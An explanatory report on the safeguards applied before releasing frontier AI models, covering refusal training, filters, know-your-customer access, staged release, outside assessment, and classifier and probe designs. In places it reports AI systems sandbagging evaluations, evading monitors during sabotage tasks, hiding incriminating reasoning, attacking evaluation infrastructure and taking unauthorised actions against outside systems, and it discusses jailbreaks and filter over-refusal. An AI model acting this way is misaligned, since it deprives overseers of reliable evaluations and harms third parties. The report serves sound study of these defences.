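# Checks before the public release of a frontier AI system: content filters, know-your-customer access and independent assessment

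## What stands between a finished AI model and its public release?

Pre-release checks are the tests and restrictions that an AI developer applies before releasing a powerful new model to the public. The developer measures what the model can do, adds filters against dangerous requests, decides which customers may use which abilities, and lets outsiders examine the result. The checks cover frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time together with the filters, tools and access rules around them. Their main purpose is to prevent serious misuse, especially for biological or chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks.

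### The model and the system around it

When training ends, the developer has a model, which is a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that a computer uses to turn a user's text into an answer. The public usually uses the model as part of a larger system, reached through an app or an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) describes such a system as a core model combined with smaller models and other software, including moderation filters.

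A safeguard is anything in the system that makes misuse harder. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline. An input filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that checks the request and can block it. An output filter does the same for the model's answer. Account rules set out what customers may do and what happens if they break the rules. Monitoring means searching past conversations for patterns that no single exchange would show.

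Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data or erase it from the model after training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that its members rely more on safeguards added after training. A model can infer missing knowledge from harmless pieces, and erased knowledge may return after modest retraining.

Anthropic's releases of September 2026 show the difference between a model and a system. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Any claim that "the model" is safe or unsafe therefore needs to specify the configuration. For the same reason, developers run two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures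 what the model can do, usually with its safeguards off, and a safeguard test measures how much of that ability users can still access with the safeguards on.

### The same answer for a vaccine researcher and an attacker

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker is dual-use, meaning that other people use it in their everyday work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of training data on biological sequences and pathogens, which lets a model assist with vaccine development but could also let it help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. The Forum judges that removing all such material would severely degrade the model for science, medicine and security.

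Current models are good enough at troubleshooting laboratory work for these checks to matter. For a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures from their own practice, none of them available online, and added three questions to each about an experiment that had gone wrong. Astra scored 48.4%, above OpenAI's warning line of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. The test required only short written answers, not bench work, so the result is weak evidence of how far a novice would get. But both a vaccine group and an attacker would value that kind of troubleshooting.

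To tell the two apart, the developer has only the words of the request, perhaps some earlier conversations, and an account that may be no more than an email address. It cannot see the user's laboratory, employer or intention. A filter can therefore miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Making a given filter stricter raises both rates.

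### The path of one biology request

Suppose that an unknown account asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing.

The settings depend on the account. Nobody has vetted this one, so it gets the general settings. If earlier activity had marked it as high-risk, OpenAI could have the model decline a wider range of dual-use questions.

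Refusal training next determines whether the model declines or starts to answer. OpenAI tested this layer with no other safeguard running. On a scale up to 1, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. On harmless requests, it scored 0.978 for avoiding needless refusals, slightly worse than the 0.989 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The dual-use score implies a 3% shortfall on OpenAI's own test prompts, which is enough to justify another safeguard in case refusal training fails.

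If the model starts to answer, activation classifiers may track patterns in its internal computation. OpenAI uses these small programs for higher-risk cases. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, and a separate check determines whether the text resumes or stops permanently.

Every conversation also goes through a two-step scan. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic falls within a guarded area, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a more thorough monitor that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The monitor would probably block an answer to the virus question if the model had not already declined it. OpenAI lists help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of what it withholds from general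 users, so an honest virologist with an unknown account would be blocked like anyone else.

OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers to make the layers less likely to fail on the same requests. It also says it worries less about one answer slipping past one layer than about persistence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Much depends on this hypothesis, including the choice to have the last safeguard look at the account and its history. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. It concedes that this is "a coarse tool" that will catch some legitimate users.

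A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term borrowed from banking, verifies who a user is, and sometimes their employer and purpose, before the developer grants access. Tiered access builds on this check by giving verified users capabilities or looser filters that the general public does not get. OpenAI's programme for biology, Trusted Access for Biology Research, admits organisations after verifying the institution and reviewing the intended use. Within the programme, the virologist may well get an answer to the virus question, although OpenAI still monitors use and blocks the most dangerous categories.

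Other developers arrange the layers differently. On Claude Fable 5, the version Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers check the prompt, and the system either refuses a flagged request or passes it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a message about the switch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Monitoring after the model has answered also varies. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep all prompts and responses on its strongest models for 30 days to find new kinds of cyberattack. Customers objected, and Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes the compromise that followed. Business customers may store the records themselves, Anthropic's software scans them periodically, and both sides receive an alert when it finds something. Only the customer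 can open the conversation that triggered the alert, so for these accounts the customer, rather than Anthropic, now judges what happened.

### How developers and outsiders test the safeguards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to score and compare models or filters. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a system to give help it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

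A third-party assessor is an evaluator from outside the developer, which may be a government institute, a non-profit or a firm. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, assessed Astra. It ran its own benchmark on a safeguarded version, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The refusal figure is well below OpenAI's own scores for refusal training alone. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests use different questions and different standards for what should be refused, but OpenAI's scores alone would give a more favorable picture.

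Whatever the tests find, some risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and this is called residual risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use despite that risk.

### The stages of release, and which ones a developer can undo

Release usually happens in steps. The developer's own staff use the model first, then a few outside testers, then verified customers, then the general public. Some developers also publish the weights. In 2023, the UK government advised companies to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that they could notice harm while it was still limited. It also treated giving an existing model new capabilities, such as internet access or the use of other software, as a stage that may need its own safeguards.

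Internal use already carries risk. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic has said keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. It also relays reports linking unreleased models to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI tightened its rules for internal work. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, and a monitoring system alerts people who can halt its work. Theft is the other internal danger, because a thief who copies the weights in effect skips all the later stages.

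Outside testers come next. Besides SecureBio, OpenAI brought in the security laboratory Irregular and four private red-teaming organisations. The UK document says that such evaluators need enough time, access to every component of the system and a version without safeguards. It recommends that they work through an interface unless their security is good enough, because a downloaded copy can leak.

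Verified customers received access next, on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers due "in the coming days". The strongest cyber capabilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. A staged release produces evidence only if the developer waits long enough to collect it, and a few days leaves little time for that.

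Up to this point the developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can tighten a filter, return to an earlier version or switch the service off. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Withdrawing a model stops further use but doesn't affect answers that users already have.

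Publishing the weights is the irreversible step. Anyone can then run and alter the open-weight model on their own machines, without the developer's filters, account rules or monitoring. Refusal training does travel with the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful training examples can be enough to undo it. Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, adds that the original developer will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others build on the weights. Publishing weights also has real benefits for research, including safety research. The UK document acknowledged these benefits and suggested that they might in some cases outweigh the risk.

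DeepSeek, a Chinese company that owes much of its popularity to open weights, now treats publishing a model's weights and offering access to the model as separate decisions. In December 2026 it published a framework that sets conditions for opening the weights of future models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek will rate each model's risks in cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It may publish a model that trails the best open models once the model has passed the standard checks. A model that matches or beats them also needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model equals the leading closed systems in even one area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the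 weights. If it can't, it can delay the release, limit some capabilities or substitute another version, but it could still offer the same model through its website and API. The framework does not withhold the weights of any particular model, and DeepSeek has yet to show how it will apply the strictest rule.

### The origins of pre-release checks in 2023

On 21 July 2023 the US government announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of such a model, with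 attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks and to cyber capabilities. They also promised to publish reports on what the tests found and to reward outsiders who discovered weaknesses.

The commitments did not mention input and output filters or know-your-customer checks. Both appear in the UK document, which the government issued that October, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The document adopted six practices from the July commitments and added three, including one on preventing and monitoring misuse. There it proposed filters on inputs and outputs, stricter customer checks for more dangerous models, looser filters for users in trusted categories, and preparations for withdrawing a model quickly. These proposals outline nearly every safeguard that applies to the virus question.

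Both texts were voluntary, as was the federal vetting of new models that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. The UK document also stated that its list was in no order of importance and that the government was not recommending any particular combination.

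## Which checks should a developer complete before release, and when?

Since 2023, the leading developers have settled on a common order for these checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes two stages. In a capability assessment, the developer finds out whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it can, the developer carries out a mitigation assessment, in which it adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to the Forum, and although each company writes its own framework, the two stages are typical of them.

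### From threat model to sign-off

Work starts with threat modelling, before the first test. The developer and specialists in the field work out who might use the model to cause harm, what resources those people have and which abilities they lack. The answers are used to choose safeguards and later to test them, since a filter that stops a curious amateur may do little against a well-funded group.

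The developer should then set a threshold for each kind of harm before it sees any results, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to set the thresholds just above the model's scores.

The developer next evaluates the model's capabilities with the safeguards off. With them on, a model that refused to answer would score below its actual ability, which would still be available to a user who got past the refusals or a thief who copied the weights. The developer then compares the result with the thresholds. A model below every threshold does not enter the second stage, so if the evaluation wrongly places a model there, the later checks never happen.

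A developer can underestimate a model by testing textbook knowledge when the real obstacle for an attacker is laboratory skill. A model might also deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It does not report that Astra did so in its real evaluations. Even so, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from a model without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can help by reviewing the design of an evaluation while the developer can still change it, and by rerunning the most important tests when a score is close to the threshold.

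Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer chooses safeguards, which can partly replace one another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that behaves more reliably may need fewer access restrictions, and that a model with published weights needs a different approach. Some safeguards take much longer to build than others, so some developers forecast their next model's capabilities and start building safeguards before the evaluation.

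The developer first tests each safeguard separately, which shows where it is weak. Testing them together can then reveal faults that appear only when they interact.

The next step, estimating the residual risk, is the least developed. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers and outside researchers had begun to explore structured ways of turning safeguard tests into risk estimates. It also noted that the acceptable level of risk depends on how the developer will deploy the model and on "the broader risk landscape". Taking deployment into account is reasonable, because a few hundred vetted customers pose less danger than the whole public. But "the broader risk landscape" is vague enough that a developer could argue its model adds little risk because rivals already offer something similar.

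Before anyone signs off, a reviewer can trace the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers to look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and assuming that attackers will fail where a simple technique might succeed. A reviewer who reads only the documents will still miss differences between the documented safeguards and those in operation.

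Only some of these steps are conditions of release. Under a typical framework, the developer must add safeguards and accept the residual risk before releasing a model that crosses a threshold. Outside assessment is optional. The Forum recommends it "where appropriate" and leaves its timing and depth to the developer. DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights instead become stricter as a model approaches the best rival systems.

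### OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company first warned in August that Astra might reach this threshold and said it was slowing the release. OpenAI therefore began to strengthen its safeguards before it had finished evaluating the model. The standard order is to evaluate first, but waiting for a firm result would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker protection inside the company.

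Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's first evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can develop attacks from known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. A perfect score does not measure the limit of an ability, and OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,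 and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Both sets start from known flaws, but the first condition concerns unknown ones. More direct evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI reports that the model discovered new vulnerabilities and combined them into working attacks on both. The definition refers to "many" targets, so the company had to extrapolate from two. It took the cautious course and announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

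At this level OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. These must protect against malicious users and against harmful actions the model takes without being asked.

OpenAI relied more than before on refusal training to stop malicious users. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI depends on filters and account monitoring to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse, which were about one in twelve in these tests.

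To test for the second danger, OpenAI built decoy tests out of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation. Each test gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although a model that recognised the decoys could also have scored zero. In OpenAI's broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which is probably a better guide to everyday use, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

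OpenAI also added monitors to all external use of Astra that involves tools. They check the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while it works), and they can stop an action that looks unauthorised. However, Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and it is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors.

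OpenAI released the model despite these findings because the evasions came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and because Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both points are fair, but the decision makes OpenAI depend more on the model behaving well just as one of its main ways of checking that behaviour has become less reliable.

OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not express the residual risk as a probability. The judgement applied to a release that withheld the strongest cyber capabilities from most users. The safeguards on the general version were stricter than OpenAI ultimately wants, and it warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue,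 but a task running through the API stops.

The timing is harder to defend. On 1 September, two days before launch, OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming and was holding back the details of its safety tests for the system card, due at launch. Outside testers had already examined the model, but nobody else could study the full evidence before customers began to get access.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer's sign-off may not be enough to keep a model available. The US directive prohibited use by foreign nationals, and capability evaluations and filter tests do not check who the users are. A developer that does not know its users' nationalities can do little under such an order except block everyone.

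### What experts expect from each check

Nobody has good data on how much each check reduces real harm, so comparisons rest on expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The experts could also call a measure infeasible if the science behind it was too immature. The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

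| Measure | Agreed that it would be effective | Called it infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 2% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | 1% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% | 2% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing procedure | 63–83% | 3% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% | 2% |
| Risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% | 3% |
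| Know-your-customer screening | relatively low | 9% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts also included third-party audits among the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. Know-your-customer screening did relatively poorly in that exercise too, and more respondents called it infeasible than any other measure. Several experts commented that it could deter less sophisticated attackers, but many doubted that it would stop states or anyone running a model on their own machines.

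The gaps between measures look more precise than they are, because nine per cent of 76 people is about seven people and two per cent is one or two. About 12 respondents specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Six of the 76 (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of the 303 people the researchers approached. Only a quarter of the 303 completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish it. The survey took place in August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the most capable models.

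The instructions also favoured the measures, because respondents had to assume that the law required each one, that the developer carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The percentages therefore describe audits and filters at their best, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may overestimate the practical effect. They did not ask about costs, so an expert could agree that a measure would work and still oppose adopting it.

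The written comments are more useful for deciding on an order. Some experts warned that a company's own assessment before deployment may be biased towards release. Others doubted that companies would stop after crossing a threshold while competitors carried on. In a preliminary survey of 15 people, one participant wrote that audits have power only if acceptable risk has been defined and models that fail are not released. This supports setting the threshold first, because otherwise an auditor can list problems but cannot fail the model. Several experts also pointed out that a patient attacker can wait for the final stage of a staged release.

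An earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), covered companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Uuk and colleagues criticise it for covering AGI broadly instead of particular risks, and for collecting ratings without the reasons behind them. Both studies include risk assessment before deployment, third-party audits, staged release and know-your-customer screening, but this overlap is weak confirmation because Uuk and colleagues drew on the earlier survey to compile their own list.

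### Harm before public release

This sequence of checks protects against harm from public release, but in 2026 several AI systems did harm before they were released. In July, OpenAI agents running the ExploitGym evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But developers run capability evaluations with safeguards off, with good reason, because they want to see the model's full ability. This makes the first check in the sequence dangerous when the model can attack computer networks.

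The Hugging Face case was one of many. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents of unauthorised action during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Those affected included the Australian government's Medicare portal, US State Department forms, and a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package. The writer thinks the true total is probably above 80, but this is a personal tally from someone whose company sells security services.

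Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in the software around its models. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The case gives some reason to temper the experts' enthusiasm for outside assessment. An outside evaluator is independent, but it also adds machines, staff and assumptions that can go wrong while the model has few restraints.

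Tests of filters and account rules still belong before public release, because until strangers have access to a model, they can misuse it only by stealing it. An AI agent can cause harm on its own as soon as it has tools and a network connection, so the risk assessment has to come earlier, and the developer has to repeat it when the model gains new access. Both ideas appear in a 2024 literature review by Uuk and colleagues, which includes recommendations to assess a model before internal use as one would before external use, and to repeat the assessment after a significant update.

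After the July break-in, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved its systems' isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI also added behaviour tests that Astra had to pass before internal use.

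On 16 October 2026, this approach became general guidance published jointly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten voluntary practices, which are chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as having in mind particularly "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", a description that fits a model undergoing a capability evaluation.

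The practices centre on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target, a control incident has the AI system as the source of the attack, although the target may well be someone else's computer system.

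The agencies address the problem of timing most directly by asking developers to carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to proceed only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work, but a developer could keep relying on an old assessment after the model or its environment had changed.

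The remaining preparations are based on the assumption that agents will look for gaps and often find them. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, limit its network connections to a short list of permitted destinations and run it in a computing environment that they discard afterwards. They should pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy its own weights or run unmonitored. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want developers to test these controls before relying on them and to have independent auditors assess them. In Anthropic's case, testing the network connection before the evaluation might have exposed the misunderstanding.

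The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keeping the logs where the agents cannot alter them. Operators can also plant canaries, which raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it should not. After an incident, operators should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights if an investigation needs them. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A developer that follows this advice must complete a new check before resuming an evaluation, even if public release is months away.

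Developers remain free to ignore the practices. In the National Law Review article, a law firm expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give them force in contracts and lawsuits. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

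The Mitiga co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for developers and offered too little to the organisations that the agents attack. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent when attacked. The list of things to monitor also omits the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, even though records of their use provide evidence not written by the agent.

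Slow disclosure strengthens this criticism. TechRadar's contributor notes that an Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. The agencies ask developers to notify affected parties and, where appropriate, share details with the public as early as feasible. Except where existing law requires them to report, developers decide how early that is.

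## How do input and output filters work?

A developer can revise an input or output filter without retraining the model it protects, whereas changing refusal training requires retraining the model. Anthropic has published the design of two generations of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, but withheld some details for security.

### From a written policy to a score

The simplest filter searches a text for forbidden words or patterns. It is fast and predictable, but it treats a history lesson about nerve gas the same as a request for help making it. Modern filters use a language model to classify text by its meaning.

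*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list, called a constitution, that describes in ordinary English what the filter should block and what it should allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting round the controls on their sale. The permitted part is far longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines, batteries and cooking. It even includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging money, because this filter is meant to block only chemical-weapons content.

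Genuine requests for chemical weapons are rare, so a language model writes most of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues use a model without refusal training to write requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model writes new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than customers.

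Developers train a language model further on labelled examples to make a classifier, which gives each text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of harm. Bigger classifiers, more examples and more ways of rewording those examples generally raised the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

The developer chooses a threshold score, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, which turn away honest users. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

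For an earlier prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the team instead put resistance to attack above almost everything else. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%, after the team had expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training examples more.

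### Stopping an answer while the model is writing it

A chatbot usually displays its answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A filter that waited for the complete answer would either delay every answer or act after the user had read the harmful part.

The output classifier in the 2025 system therefore produces a new score after every token. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given the part written so far. Every training example has a single label *y* for the whole text, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens, training reduces the sum over all positions of

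−[*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)].

This penalty is small when the estimate is close to the label and grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. Later in training, the researchers gradually replace *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches real use, because the user sees nothing more once one score crosses the threshold, even if the rest would have been harmless.

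Some harmful text can still reach the user before the output classifier stops an answer. Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 answers that a model without refusal training had given to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts when it checked complete answers. The researchers then cut the blocked answers at the point where the output classifier would have intervened, and another model classified 117 of the shortened answers as already harmful. Counting these as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

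The software around the classifier can also fail. During the first large attack test, a fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to this fault.

### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

In the 2025 design, one classifier checks only the request and another checks only the answer. But many answers are hard to interpret without the request. "Yes, but double the second quantity" could be about a cake recipe or part of dangerous instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks on the 2025 system exploited this separation.

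The exchange classifier that replaced the older pair of filters first scores the request alone, then scores the answer together with the request as the answer is generated. Per attempt, red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often as in the older pair. However, it cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the answers than the older system did.

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can be set to flag exchanges more readily. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first uses about 0.33 on every exchange and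 the second adds an average of 0.10. The first stage thus accounts for about 77% of the total, so it is the obvious place to look for further savings.

The next version replaced that first classifier with a probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, and these activations normally serve no purpose once the token is finished. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

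*p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **a**ₜ + *b*)

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, **w** holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

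Training a probe to judge unfinished text is hard because two conversations can share the same harmless opening and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the positions that the probe already scores as likely harmful. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a heavy penalty. They also average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a block.

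In their tests, the probe caught attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A probe also depends on one model's internal patterns, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain it for each new version.

The January 2026 system combines a probe with a Haiku classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing.

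### The price of each generation

Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the share of it that a filter refuses is a fair guide to the false-positive rate. These are the published figures:

| System | Added to the cost of running the model | Cost relative to the rebuilt older system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 (chemical weapons only) | 23.7% | not given | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
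| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | not given | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | not given | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | not given | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier, January 2026 | about 1% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic compares the 2025 figure of 0.38% with the 2026 figure of 0.05% and describes an 87% drop in refusals, which overstates the improvement. The earlier figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the two teams measured different traffic with different thresholds and policies. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073%, so by that measure refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade without a probe, so the reasons to use the probe are cost and resistance to attack.

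The reduction in compute is real, but the drop from 23.7% to 1% isn't a like-for-like comparison either. The 2025 figure applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 2026 figure to Claude Opus 4.0, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. The fairer comparison is with the rebuilt older system, which used nearly 30 times as much compute as the new one. Part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering. In the two-stage cascade, for example, updating the second classifier alone cut compute use by a factor of three.

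The old filters used a lot of compute mainly because they had to process so much input. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. A separate classifier has to process all that input again, even when the answer is one line.

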